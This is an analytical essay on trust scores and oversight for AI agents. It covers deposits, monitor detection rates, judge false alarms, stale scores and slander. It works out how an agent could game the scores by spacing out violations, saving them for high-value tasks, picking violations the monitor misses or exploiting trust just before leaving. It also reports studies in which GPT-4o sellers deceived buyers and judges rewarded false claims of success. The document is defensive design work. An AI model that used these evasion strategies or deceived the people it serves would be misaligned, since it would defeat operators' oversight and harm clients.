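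The admission threshold provides most of the protection. With λ = 0.9, an agent at 0.95 could submit six worthless skills in a row and still be above a revocation threshold of 0.5, but the system would have rejected all six. It is less clear when the agent would lose its deposit. According to one passage, the system updates the agent's score only after a skill passes. If so, every result that enters the average is above the admission threshold, and an agent with a good starting score could never fall below a lower revocation threshold. The deposit can deter agents only if rejected skills also count toward the score.

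How large should a deposit be? Suppose an agent's owner can gain v from a violation, and the chance that somebody discovers and proves it is q. The owner keeps the gain but loses the deposit D with probability q, so cheating doesn't pay if

v ≤ qD

An exposure limit ties the value at risk to the deposit. With a deposit of $1,000 and a 60% chance of proving that the agent cheated, the agent should never be able to take more than $600. This calculation ignores the future earnings that the agent would lose by cheating, so it is conservative for an agent with a lot of work ahead.

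The limit has to cover the total amount at risk with the agent at any one time. If ten buyers each give the agent a $600 job against the same $1,000 deposit, it can take $6,000. Delays in detecting violations also increase the amount at risk. An agent that handles $100 a day, where violations take 30 days to detect, always has $3,000 at risk and needs a deposit of $5,000. Limits on separate agents can also fail when one owner or workflow uses several of them. Microsoft (2026) describes a customer-service workflow in which ten agents each stay within budget but together spend too much. The toolkit can limit their combined spending.

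### Objections to hard limits

Fixed rules cover only what their authors thought of. An agent with permission to read customer records and permission to send email can leak the records without exceeding either permission. Defenders of scores can argue that a monitor might notice something odd even if nobody wrote a rule against it. Microsoft's toolkit tries to do this by comparing how often an agent used each kind of action in the last hour with its rate over the last 30 days. Under the formula in Microsoft's May draft, an agent sets off the alarm if one call in 20 is of a kind it has never made before, even if those calls are harmless. But the comparison shows no difference if the agent sends as many emails as usual and only the recipient changes.

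The score often misses unforeseen conduct too, and some hard limits handle it better. A limit on how many customer records an agent can read in an hour restricts every method of stealing them, including ones nobody has invented yet. Refusing everything that isn't explicitly allowed also helps, because the agent can't use a new tool until somebody has allowed it.

Deposits have more serious limitations. They work only where people can put a price on the harm and prove who caused it. A deposit can make up for a lost payment but can't make a leaked medical file private again. It is also pointless within one company, since the company would be paying itself. An attacker who expects to gain more than the deposit will accept losing it, so a deposit also needs an exposure limit.

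Honest owners also lose deposits when the evidence is wrong. If one job in 250 ends in a false finding, a $1,000 deposit costs an honest agent an average of $4 per job, which could be more than a small job earns. In one test, Gao and colleagues' checker was right about all 50 models, only ten of which were dishonest. But it misjudged 16% of 1,478 features of real-world scripts. That error rate may be acceptable for sending a script to a human reviewer, but it is far too high for confiscating money.

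Deposits can also shut out small operators who do excellent work but can't afford to lock up $5,000. Strict admission can exclude good agents even when no money is involved. Gao and colleagues point out that it can reject honest agents that are merely unusual, and a jointly trained model then loses what they would have contributed. The best response to the deposit problem is to scale each operator's exposure limit to its deposit instead of demanding the same deposit from everyone. An operator with $200 could start with jobs worth up to $120, at the same 60% chance of proof. For a newcomer, this may be easier than building a reputation, because a deposit works from the first day. Deposits also make it less attractive to drop a damaged identity and return under a new one, since the new identity needs its own deposit.

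Even with good limits, a score helps in choosing among the permitted agents. Suppose several tool agents can look up orders, and a mistake costs at most $20. If one agent makes mistakes in 1% of lookups and another in 10%, choosing the first saves $1.80 per lookup on average if each mistake costs the full $20. Both agents stay within the limit, so it can't be used to choose between them. The limit also doesn't stop an agent from losing $19 on every job, whereas with even a simple smoothed score, that agent would soon get less work.

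## How much of an agent's conduct the score sees

Smoothing, asymmetric penalties, evidence counts and ledgers all depend on what the monitor records. If an agent leaks ten addresses and the monitor records three, the other seven can't lower the score. The detection rate, γ (gamma), is the share of violations that the monitor records. The effect of the missed violations depends on how the system treats a round in which the monitor recorded no violations.

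### Violations that leave no mark

Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, consider a seller of refurbished phones who knows which phones are faulty. The signal is 1 when the seller admits a fault and 0 when the seller hides a fault and somebody finds out. Sound phones and undetected lies leave the score unchanged. An AI agent that can either report its own mistakes or hide them is in a similar position.

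Suppose the seller lies about a share u of the faulty phones. For each faulty phone, the score T rises by (1 − λ)(1 − T) with probability 1 − u, and falls by (1 − λ)T with probability γu. It settles where the two balance. The factor 1 − λ cancels, which leaves:

(1 − u)(1 − T) = γuT

T = (1 − u) / (1 − u + γu)

With u = 0.2 and γ = 0.3, the resting score is 0.93, although the seller is honest about only 80% of faulty phones. Out of 100 faulty phones, the seller admits the fault in 80 and lies about the other 20, and buyers discover about six of the lies. That leaves evidence in 86 cases, and the score is the share of those in which the seller was honest, 80/86. The number of sound phones affects how fast the score moves but not where it settles.

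The gap between the score and the true honesty rate is largest at u = 1/(1 + √γ), where it equals (1 − √γ)/(1 + √γ). For γ = 0.3, the largest gap is 0.29, which occurs when a seller lies about 65% of faulty phones and has a score of 0.65.

### When silence counts as good conduct

Trust scores for AI agents are often more generous than this. In SGTO-MAS, an agent gets a high signal for any round in which the monitor finds nothing wrong, even if there was something to find. Suppose the signal is 0 for a recorded violation and 1 otherwise. The average signal is then 1 − γu, and the score settles where another average round leaves it unchanged:

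T = λT + (1 − λ)(1 − γu)

T = 1 − γu

The table compares the two conventions for γ = 0.3.

| Share of rounds with a violation | True compliance | Score if unnoticed violations change nothing | Score if they count as compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |

If silence counts as compliance, the gap is (1 − γ)u, so it keeps growing as the agent gets worse. An agent that breaks the rules in every round still scores 0.70.

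No choice of λ removes this bias, because λ cancels out of both results. It affects only how quickly the score settles and how much it fluctuates afterwards. At λ = 0.99, an agent with violations in 20% of rounds has an average score of 0.94 with a standard deviation of 0.017, so its true compliance rate of 0.80 is about eight standard deviations below that average. Counting evidence doesn't remove the bias either. After 5,000 rounds without forgetting, the Beta score would be 0.94 with a standard deviation of 0.003, so the operator would be very confident in an estimate that is 0.14 too high.

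One advantage of light smoothing is that a misbehaving agent's score can sometimes fall below the threshold even when its average is above it. Suppose an agent leaks an address in every round, and its signal is −0.1 when the monitor notices and 0.95 when it doesn't. Its score averages 0.64. If the threshold is 0.5, the score is below it in about a tenth of rounds at λ = 0.9, but almost never at λ = 0.99.

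A heavier penalty can correct the resting score. If unnoticed violations leave the score unchanged, it settles at exactly 1 − u when each recorded violation counts 1/γ times as much as a compliant round, or about 3.3 times as much at γ = 0.3. But the designer has to know γ to set this weight, and false alarms get the same extra weight.

### What judging models miss

The monitor is often a second language model that reads the agent's work. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) measured how much such a monitor missed for an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Human reviewers read one batch of test conversations in full and found nine recurring problems. The automatic check that decides whether a conversation has failed caught two of them, or 22% (95% confidence interval, 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged none, while the reviewers confirmed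 23 defects.

With γ = 0.22, an agent that breaks a rule in 20% of rounds has a resting score of 1 − 0.22 × 0.2, or about 0.96. An operator with a threshold of 0.9 would typically keep an agent that broke the rules in up to 45% of rounds. This figure is rough because the estimate of γ comes from nine problems at one company, and a recurring problem isn't the same as a single violation. The operator would still tolerate violations in 18% of rounds at the top of the confidence interval for γ, and in every round at the bottom.

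The judging model detected many more problems than the check recorded. It wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of these notes described problems with confirming the order or with the contents of the cart. But the judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so 113 of the 114 problems counted against brand voice. The check did not use those scores. It recorded only crashes, missing replies and failures on a few fixed tests. γ therefore depends on every step between detecting a violation and recording it, so installing a better judge may not help.

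Judges can also report violations where there are none. In *PROBE* (2026), two of the researchers checked a judging model's verdicts on whether agents had broken any of four policies. The judge reported violations in 77% of 207 cases, while the researchers found them in 20%. It missed only four of the 42 real violations, so γ was about 0.90, but it flagged 121 of the 165 compliant cases.

If the monitor also wrongly flags a share ε of compliant rounds, it flags γu + ε(1 − u) of all rounds, a standard formula that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to judging models. The resting score becomes:

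T = 1 − ε − (γ − ε)u

With the error rates from *PROBE*, a perfectly honest agent would score 0.27, and one that broke the rules in 20% of rounds would score 0.23. The judge catches nearly every violation, but the two scores are close because the difference between them depends on γ − ε, which is only 0.17. A judge that checks every step has more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags a proportion p of tool calls, a clean run of n calls gets at least one flag with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, as *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) points out. If p is 2%, a clean run of 15 calls has a 26% chance of being flagged.

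A single γ also hides differences between kinds of violation. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a set of fixed rules caught every fault of four types and no faults of the other two types. Judges that saw only the final reply could not detect faults that left the reply unchanged. For example, such a judge would pass an agent that answered a customer correctly but also sent the customer's address to an outsider.

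Trust scores could reward dishonesty. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether five judging models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, could tell when an agent falsely claimed to have finished a task. Given one false claim and one true one, the best setup rated the false claim as more suspicious only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges also tended to rate runs lower when the agent admitted failure than when it falsely claimed success. With such a judge, an agent would lose more trust by admitting a failure than by lying about it. Newer models may do better, but an operator should test a judge for both problems before using its verdicts in a trust score.

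### Correcting for what the monitor misses

Anyone who knows γ can work backwards from the score to the violation rate. If unnoticed violations change nothing, the formula is

u = (1 − T) / (1 − (1 − γ)T)

If they count as compliance, it is

u = (1 − T) / γ

In Arcaklioglu and Eksin's model, a seller gains essentially nothing from managing its score when buyers make this correction. But to make it, the reader has to know how the system scores unnoticed violations. With γ = 0.3, a score of 0.70 means violations in 59% of rounds if unnoticed violations leave the score unchanged, and in every round if they count as compliance.

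Because the correction divides by 0.3, it also more than triples every random fluctuation. For the agent with violations in 20% of rounds, the corrected estimate has a standard deviation of 18 percentage points at λ = 0.9 and about 6 points at λ = 0.99. The estimate at λ = 0.9 is nearly useless. Heavier smoothing therefore makes the correction more reliable, though it can't remove the bias.

When a check raises false alarms, the correction becomes u = (1 − T − ε)/(γ − ε). *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this correction is unstable when γ − ε is small. For the judge in *PROBE*, the correction would multiply random errors by about six. Zhang and colleagues point out that it fails completely when a check never flags anything, because the score is then perfect whatever the agent does.

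### Estimating γ with random audits

An operator can't find γ in the monitor's own logs, because they don't show what it missed. Reviewing the flagged rounds reveals false alarms but not misses, so the operator has to choose rounds at random, flagged or not, and have somebody examine them closely. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates a judge's error rates from human-labelled examples and proposes a way of choosing the examples that narrows the margin of error.

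Suppose reviewers audit 200 rounds and find 40 violations, of which the monitor had recorded 12. The estimate of γ, the share of violations the monitor records, is 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.18 to 0.45. If rounds with no recorded violation count as compliant, a score of 0.94 could mean violations in 13% to 33% of rounds. If only 1% of rounds contained a violation, reviewers would need to audit about 4,000 rounds to get the same precision.

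Very small samples can give impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a judge of film recommendations when one of the judge's error rates was estimated from three labelled examples. Three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

A random audit estimates the violation rate directly, but estimating γ as well lets the operator audit a few hundred rounds across all agents and then correct each agent's score. This correction assumes that the monitor misses the same share of every agent's violations, which is doubtful when the agents use different models. An agent that knows the monitor's weaknesses can also choose violations the monitor is likely to miss.

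Even the wording of a policy can change what a judge detects. In one case from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), an agent republished copyrighted health information. A DeepSeek model judged this safe in all three runs under the original policy, but unsafe under two rewordings with the same meaning. Operators should therefore repeat the audit when they edit the policy.

The detection rate may also depend on the score if trusted agents get less supervision, as *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes. Suppose the monitor catches 60% of violations by agents with scores below 0.9 and 20% by agents with scores above it. If undetected violations count as compliance, the score of an agent that breaks the rules in 20% of rounds settles around 0.88 under close supervision and 0.96 under light supervision. At λ = 0.99, chance variation is enough to lift the score from 0.88 to above 0.9,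 and after that it will rarely fall back, even though the agent still breaks the rules just as often.

### Agents that get no work

Jamshidi's SGTO-MAS updates the trust scores of only the agents that took part in a query, so about 16 of the 20 scores don't change on a typical query. Those scores tend to be too low, since an agent is most likely to stop being selected after a run of bad luck. An agent whose score is too high keeps getting work, and new signals bring the score down. Scores that are too low can therefore last much longer than scores that are too high.

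An operator can fix this by sending some queries to agents the system would otherwise leave out. Suppose the system picks one of three tool agents per query and never picks an honest one whose score is frozen at 0.80, though its signals would average 0.95. If 5% of queries go at random to the two unused agents, each gets about one query in 40. At λ = 0.9, the honest agent needs 11 rounds to pass 0.9, or about 440 queries. These should be low-stakes queries, since some unused agents deserve their low scores. The operator could also run unused agents in the background and discard their answers, which takes extra computing time but keeps bad answers from reaching customers.

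Arcaklioglu and Eksin consider a milder version of the problem, in which only buying the phone can reveal a seller's lie. A seller with a low score makes fewer sales, so buyers discover fewer of its lies. In their simulations, limiting discovery to purchases increased the seller's overall sales by 7% to 14%. Unlike an unused agent in SGTO-MAS, a seller with a low score can still recover, because the system records honest admissions even when nobody buys.

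Even agents that get work may receive signals that have little to do with their conduct. In Jamshidi's tests, the system based each query's risk values on the type of threat it represented, and used the same values when it logged risk. If those values also went into the risk penalty, an agent would lose trust for receiving a dangerous query, even if it handled the query well.

### Scores that are out of date

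A score can also be accurate when computed but wrong by the time somebody uses it. Hood's AGTP draft addresses this by requiring every score to carry a timestamp showing when the issuer computed it. Readers must reject a score without a timestamp. The issuer signs the score and timestamp together, so nobody can attach a new timestamp to an old score.

Hood recommends a maximum score age for each kind of action: 24 hours for read-only requests, five minutes for actions that change something outside the agent, one minute for delegating elevated authority, and 30 seconds for purchases. For agents that make purchases, the draft also tells issuers to refresh scores at least every five minutes. If an issuer refreshed a score only once every five minutes, it would be fresh enough for a purchase just a tenth of the time. The draft says elsewhere that issuers should keep most scores within the age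 limits, which would require much more frequent updates.

If a hijacked agent handles ten orders a minute, it can leak 50 addresses in the five minutes before a reader has to fetch a new score. In this case, the delay in reading the score does far more damage than smoothing at λ = 0.9, since six recorded leaks are enough to bring the smoothed score below 0.5.

The rule also allows stale evidence, because it measures only the age of the calculation. An issuer could recompute an idle agent's score today from last year's jobs, and the result would count as fresh. A second timestamp, for the latest observation, would let readers spot this.

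### A new model under an old name

Recent evidence can also describe an agent that has since changed. A provider may replace the model, or an owner may rewrite the agent's instructions or give it new tools, without changing its identity or score. Hood's draft attaches the score to an agent ID, and none of the trust-score fields records which model or instructions produced the conduct. At λ = 0.99, the old model's conduct still makes up half of the score 69 rounds after the change.

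One remedy is to store a fingerprint of the model version, instructions and tools with each score, and to give old evidence less weight when the fingerprint changes. Hood recommends that new agents start between 0.40 and 0.60. If every change reset the score to that range, the owner of an agent with a score of 0.20 could raise its score by changing one word of its instructions. It would be safer to let a reset lower a score but never raise it. An owner who had repaired the agent would then have to prove it through new work or supervised tests.

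Fingerprints also fail if a provider changes a model without changing its version name. Running the same test tasks every day could reveal some of these changes. The new model may also make mistakes that the monitor is worse at detecting, so the operator would need a new audit to check whether the old estimate of γ still holds.

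## Whether an agent gains by building trust and then spending it

An agent can raise its score by following every rule until the system trusts it, misuse that trust, and then behave well again until the score recovers. This strategy is called build-and-exploit. Whether it benefits the agent depends on how many violations a good score allows and how much the agent gains from them.

### How many violations a score allows

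Suppose the signal is 1 for an honest round and 0 for a violation, the monitor records every violation, and the agent needs a score of at least 0.7 to keep its job. If an agent with a perfect score starts breaking the rules every round, its score after k violations is λᵏ. At λ = 0.9, that is 0.729 after three violations and 0.656 after four, so the agent can commit four in a row before it loses its job. At λ = 0.99 it can commit 36, and at λ = 0.5 only one.

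An agent that wants to keep its job has to space its violations out. To see how many it can commit in the long run, write the update as a change in the score:

T(t+1) − T(t) = (1 − λ)(x(t) − T(t))

Adding up both sides over N rounds cancels everything on the left except the last score minus the first, which can't be more than 1 in either direction. The right side is (1 − λ)N times the difference between the average signal and the average score. That difference must shrink to zero as N grows, so the average signal equals the average score in the long run. The average signal is the share of honest rounds. If the score never falls below θ, the agent can break the rules in at most a share 1 − θ of rounds in the long run, or 30% here.

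Over a shorter period, the agent can also use up the trust it started with. Starting from a perfect score, its violations over N rounds can't exceed

(1 − θ)N + (1 − θ)/(1 − λ)

The second term is a one-off allowance of 3 violations at λ = 0.9 and 30 at λ = 0.99. Heavier smoothing increases this allowance but does not change the long-run limit of 30%.

An agent can't always reach that limit, because each violation lowers the score by a whole step. At λ = 0.9, it needs a score of at least 0.778 before a violation to stay above 0.7 afterwards, and it then needs three honest rounds to return to 0.778. At λ = 0.5, a single violation lowers even a perfect score to 0.5, so the agent can't commit any and stay above 0.7.

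That changes if agents below the threshold still get less sensitive work, as in the lower tiers of Microsoft's toolkit. An agent can then break the rules in every round in which its score meets the threshold, and rebuild its score on the less sensitive work. The last column of the table shows how often it can do this.

| λ | Violations in a row from a perfect score | Long-run share of rounds if the score never falls below 0.7 | Long-run share if the agent can rebuild below 0.7 |
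|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | none | 40% |
| 0.9 | 4 | 25% | 33% |
| 0.99 | 36 | nearly 30% | about 30% |

So light smoothing is the strictest setting if an agent with a low score gets no work, and the most lenient if it gets easier work. An operator who offers probation should score the easier work separately, so that an agent can't regain access to customer records by looking up delivery dates.

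The limit also depends on the penalty and the monitor. Suppose a recorded violation gives a signal of −c, and the monitor records only a share γ of violations and treats the rest as honest rounds. If the agent breaks the rules in a share u of rounds, its average signal is 1 − γ(1 + c)u. To keep its average score at θ or above, it needs

u ≤ (1 − θ) / (γ(1 + c))

With c = 1 and perfect detection, the limit is 15% of rounds. If the monitor catches only 30% of violations, the limit rises to 50%, and without the extra penalty (c = 0) it rises to 100%. An agent can't predict which violations the monitor will catch, so it would stay somewhat below the limit.

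These figures suggest that a burst of violations is a poor way to use a good score. At λ = 0.9, an agent that commits four violations in a row needs 34 honest rounds to get back to 0.99. If it repeats this cycle, it breaks the rules in about 11% of rounds, compared with the 25% it could reach by committing one violation every fourth round. A long build-up makes sense only if some rounds are worth much more than others.

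### A hundred small tasks and one large one

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lists five weaknesses of reputation systems, following *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Reid Kerr and Robin Cohen, 2009). One is value imbalance, in which an agent earns trust on low-stakes work and misuses it on high-stakes work.

Suppose an agent could steal $1 on each of a hundred small tasks and $1,000 on one large task. It does the small tasks honestly, which raises its score to almost exactly 1 even if it started at 0.5. Then it steals the $1,000. At λ = 0.9, its score falls to 0.9, still far above the threshold, and another hundred honest small tasks restore it. The agent has broken the rules in under 1% of rounds but taken 91% of the money it could have stolen. If it had cheated on every fourth small task instead, it would have made $25.

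The obvious remedy is to give valuable tasks more weight, as Jøsang and Ismail suggested. The system could treat the $1,000 task as a thousand rounds, multiplying the old score by λ¹⁰⁰⁰ instead of λ. The theft would then reduce the score to almost 0. In the long run, the agent could cheat on at most 30% of its work by value, regardless of when it cheated.

Weighting doesn't prevent the first theft, though, because the score falls only afterwards. It also lets one large honest job offset a long record of small thefts. And it requires knowing what each violation would be worth to the agent, which may have little to do with the price of the job. Looking up an order might cost the client a few cents but give the agent access to a customer database worth thousands of dollars. Limiting what the agent can reach during a cheap job is therefore safer than trying to estimate what it could gain from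 a violation.

### Delay and exit

Delay is another weakness, because bad ratings can take time to appear. If every signal reaches the score ten rounds late, an agent can commit ten more violations before it loses its place. The total is then 11 violations at λ = 0.5, 14 at λ = 0.9 and 46 at λ = 0.99. The long-run limit doesn't change, because every signal counts eventually. But delay removes much of the advantage of light smoothing, and an operator who lowers λ after a burst of violations may find that the problem was slow complaints.

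Delay is most useful to an agent that is about to leave. An agent in its last rounds has no future work to lose, so a falling score doesn't deter it. Lei and colleagues cite a similar pattern among human sellers, from a 2010 study of eBay by Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu, in which negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers left. The owner of an AI agent may know exactly when the agent will stop work, for instance because a contract ends or the provider retires the model.

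The more an agent exploits its trust along the way, the less it has left to exploit at the end. If it has kept its score near 0.7 by cheating regularly, one more violation takes it below the threshold, whereas at λ = 0.9 it takes four to do the same to an agent with a perfect score. So the agents with the best records can do the most damage just before they leave. No choice of λ solves this, but a deposit that the operator holds for some time after the last job would help.

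The remaining weaknesses involve new identities. An agent can cheat before others have any ratings to judge it by, or abandon an identity with poor ratings and return under a new one.

### Why cycles gain little when every round is worth the same

Arcaklioglu and Eksin analysed build-and-exploit mathematically, using their seller of refurbished phones. A seller that admits a fault makes no sale that round. If it claims the phone is sound, buyers are more likely to believe it when its score is high. Each lie raises the chance of a sale now but may reduce sales later.

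In the main example, 30% of phones are sound, buyers detect 30% of lies, and a faulty phone costs a buyer as much as a sound one is worth. A seller that never lies sells only its sound phones, or 0.300 phones per round. A seller that always lies also sells 0.300 phones per round, because its score is 0 and buyers rarely believe it. The best policy between these two is to describe half of its faulty phones as sound, which keeps the seller's score at about 0.77 and sells 0.4225 phones per round.

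This is 41% more than an honest agent earns, but the gain comes from undetected lies rather than from cycling between building trust and spending it. It almost disappears when buyers correct for those lies.

To show that cycles add nothing, Arcaklioglu and Eksin treat trust as a stock that the seller builds up or runs down. At any given score, a small amount of trust is worth the same in sales whether the seller is gaining it or spending it. Over a full cycle, the score returns to where it started, so these gains and losses cancel out. That leaves the seller with an average of what it would earn by staying at each score it passes through, which can't be higher than what it would earn by staying at the best one.

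By their formula, a seller that repeatedly builds its score up to 0.95 and then lies until it falls to 0.5 sells about 0.404 phones per round, only 4% less than it would under the best steady policy. An agent with any other reason to cycle this way might easily accept that loss.

The proof is exact only in the limit where the score moves very slowly. For faster scores, the theorem allows an extra gain proportional to 1 − λ. In the main example with λ = 0.95, this allowance is about 0.39 sales per round, nearly as much as the best policy earns in total, so the theorem alone provides little evidence about a score that moves this fast. Better evidence comes from a numerical search for the best possible policy at that speed, which found nothing that beat a simple rule by more than 0.0005 sales per round. Under that rule, the seller lies whenever its score is above a cutoff and tells the truth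 whenever it is below. This is technically a cycle too, but a small one, because the score stays within a band 0.05 wide.

A seller can still gain once by running down a high score. At λ = 0.95, a seller that starts with a score of 0.95 makes about seven extra sales as its score falls to the best level. The gain is proportional to 1/(1 − λ), so at λ = 0.99 it would be about 35 sales. This matters mostly for agents that are about to leave or that have taken over somebody else's good record.

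Arcaklioglu and Eksin found two exceptions, the first of which is a cost for switching between honesty and lying. When each switch cost 1% of a sale, the best band widened to 0.05, and at 2% it reached 0.10, the widest they tried. But a seller can avoid this cost by lying about half of its faulty phones, chosen at random. An AI agent might also need only a changed instruction to switch.

The second exception is seasonal demand. When the value of a sale rose and fell by 50% over a season of 200 rounds, a seller that built trust before the peak and spent it at the peak earned 5.4% more than one with a constant cutoff. With a season of 400 rounds the gain was 1.3%, and with 1,000 it was negligible.

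This second exception matters much more for AI agents. Every sale in the model is equally valuable except in the seasonal test, so the model doesn't cover value imbalance. If a predictable 50% swing makes cycling worthwhile, a single task worth a thousand times the others should easily do so. The result is reassuring for an agent that answers similar queries all day, but not for one that occasionally handles a large payment.

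### When agents compete for the work

How much a bad score hurts an agent also depends on whether someone else can do the job. Akavipat, Al-Ameen and colleagues (2018), in *ReDS*, studied peer-to-peer networks in which computers find files by passing requests to one another. A malicious computer can return false results, so each computer keeps private scores for the ones it deals with. *ReDS* calls building trust and then exploiting it an oscillation attack.

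In the analysis, one attacker and one honest computer compete for each request. The attacker's score follows exponential smoothing, and the honest computer's score is fixed. Each computer's chance of being chosen is proportional to its score raised to a power β (beta). A computer with half its rival's score gets a third of the requests when β = 1 and practically none when β = 100.

At λ = 0.5 and β = 100, the attacker made exactly one attack. This halved its score, and it never received another request that would let it rebuild the score. At λ = 0.99 and β = 100, it could attack at most 7.1% of requests under any of the tested strategies. A single attack lowers the score by only 1% at this λ, but if the two computers started with equal scores, that cuts the attacker's chance of selection from 50% to 27%.

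With β = 1, the attack worked much better. In one run at λ = 0.99, the attacker still received about 32% of requests even though its score settled around 0.42. At that score, it attacked about 58% of the requests it handled, or nearly a fifth of all requests. Akavipat and colleagues' conclusion that oscillation gives an attacker little or no advantage holds only when the system strongly prefers the highest score.

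A permission threshold is closer to the weak preference, because an agent at 0.71 gets the same access as one at 0.99. Choosing the best-scoring agent for each job would deter exploitation more, but it can be very unfair. At λ = 0.5 and β = 100, an honest computer that failed once by accident would lose its work just as the attacker did. This unfairness can't appear in the analysis, because the honest computer's score is fixed.

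Akavipat and colleagues also leave open the case of an attacker that interferes only with requests for one particular file and handles all others properly. This is a form of value imbalance, and neither competition nor smoothing does much to prevent it, because the attacker's average conduct is excellent.

### What language models did in a simulated market

Lei and colleagues tested whether AI agents would exploit a reputation system without being told to. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to play ten sellers and ten buyers over ten rounds, and repeated each version of the market five times. Sellers knew the quality of their products, while buyers found out only after paying. The researchers fixed the prices, so sellers could gain an unfair advantage only by lying about quality.

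A high-quality product cost $4 to make and sold for $8. A low-quality one cost $2 and sold for $3, or for $8 if the seller claimed it was high quality. Lying therefore earned the seller $6 per product, compared with $4 for honestly selling a high-quality one. Buyers rated each purchase with a thumbs up or thumbs down.

In a second version of the market, sellers could also back a claim with escrow, money they would forfeit if the claim was false. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1, and a seller caught falsely claiming high quality lost $8, turning the $6 profit into a $2 loss. Cheating on these products pays less than honesty if buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims.

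| | Ratings alone | Ratings and escrow |
|---|---|---|
| Sales per run | 357 | 462 |
| Deceptive sales per run | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Deceptive share of sales | 13% | 3% |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

So the agents cheated without being told to, and escrow greatly reduced the cheating. The size of the effect is less certain, because the researchers also report 131.6 deceptive listings per run with ratings alone, almost three times the figure in the table, and don't explain the difference. Escrow also helped much less when the researchers told sellers that competitors were cutting prices. Sellers then made 9.8 deceptive sales per run with ratings alone and 8.0 with escrow, a difference well within the variation between runs.

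The experiment is weaker evidence about building trust and then exploiting it. The researchers told sellers that a higher rating might attract more buyers, but every product sold whatever the seller's rating. In the market with ratings alone, cheating did not reduce a seller's sales, so a seller had no need to build trust first. A seller could have made up to $54 a round by lying about everything it sold, compared with $16 by selling only high-quality products and describing them honestly. The sellers averaged about $12, partly because they left much of their budget unspent. GPT-4o deceived buyers but was not very good at profiting from it. Newer models are much more capable and might do better.

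In every round, the researchers also asked the sellers questions about the five weaknesses, each with two possible answers. The sellers always said they would sell low-quality goods if the round were the last. They chose the exploitative answer 63% of the time for returning under a new identity, 43% for the period before buyers had any ratings, 23% for value imbalance and 16% for delay.

These answers are poor predictors of conduct. The sellers knew which round was the last, but from the second round on, low-quality sales, both honest and deceptive, stayed at roughly 10 to 13 per round. If every seller had done what it said, there could have been up to 90 in the last round. The question on value imbalance asked whether the seller would cut prices to gain a reputation quickly, which honest businesses also commonly do. Lei and colleagues found more talk of deception in the sellers' written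 reasoning in rounds 8 to 10, but the sales are better evidence of how the sellers behaved.

A better test would vary the value of the jobs and let buyers avoid sellers with bad ratings. Without both, an experiment can show that an agent will cheat when there is no penalty, but not whether it would build trust in order to cheat later.

### Whether one average is the best motivator

A trust score can also discourage violations. Suppose an agent earns $1 per round for each point of its score, and a violation lowers one signal from 1 to 0. If the agent stays forever and values all future income equally, the violation loses it $1 in total, whatever the value of λ.

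Now suppose there is a 5% chance after each round that the agent leaves for good. Let s = 0.95 be the chance that it stays. Its expected loss is then

s(1 − λ) / (1 − sλ)

This is 90 cents at λ = 0.5, 66 cents at λ = 0.9 and only 16 cents at λ = 0.99, because heavy smoothing delays most of the punishment until the agent may have left. If the monitor catches only 30% of violations, the figure for λ = 0.99 falls to about 5 cents, and an agent that can gain 10 cents by cheating has an incentive to cheat.

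The λ that best predicts an agent's conduct may therefore be bad for influencing it. Muth's argument implies that heavy smoothing predicts best when conduct drifts slowly and the monitor is noisy, but an agent under heavy smoothing can learn that one violation will hardly change its score. Light smoothing deters better, but it punishes honest agents more for accidents.

*Motivational Ratings* (Hörner and Lambert, 2021) studies this problem using a standard economic model of a worker whose pay depends on a rating. In the model, the rating that produces the most effort combines two processes, each of which needs only its own latest value for the next update. A single exponential average therefore does not always produce the most effort.

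An operator can apply the same idea by keeping two scores and suspending an agent if either falls too low. Suppose the fast score has λ = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.4, and the slow one has λ = 0.99 and a threshold of 0.9. An agent falls below the fast threshold at its second violation in a row, and the slow threshold limits violations to 10% of rounds in the long run. An honest agent with accidents in 1% of rounds would fall below the fast threshold only after two accidents within three rounds, which happens about once in 5,000 rounds.

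A single score with λ = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.85 sets almost the same limits, but it would suspend the honest agent about once in 1,700 rounds. The second score therefore cuts wrongful suspensions by about two-thirds and requires storing one more number per agent. It still can't stop an agent from saving its one violation for the thousand-dollar task.

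## Who can change a score without writing to it

A rival can get an honest agent excluded by submitting false ratings. Suppose the agent's score is 0.95, the system treats each client's rating as a signal, and the rival submits five ratings of 0. Each one multiplies the score by λ. At λ = 0.9, the score falls to 0.56, which is below most thresholds. If the agent still gets work, it needs ten honest rounds to return to 0.8. The same five ratings would lower the score to 0.90 at λ = 0.99 and to 0.03 at λ = 0.5.

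Hoffman and colleagues call this slandering and point out that defenses against it have drawbacks. If negative ratings have little effect, slander does less harm, but a dishonest agent can also misbehave for longer. If a system ignored negative ratings altogether, nobody could use them to warn others about a bad agent. Rules that take trust away faster than they restore it make slander more effective.

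False praise works more slowly than slander. At λ = 0.9, accomplices need 18 false ratings of 1 to lift a bad agent from 0.4 to 0.9. The difference is large near the top of the scale, where a false 0 lowers a score of 0.95 by 0.095 and a false 1 raises it by only 0.005. If two good agents compete for the same work, each therefore gains much more from a false 0 for its rival than from a false 1 for itself.

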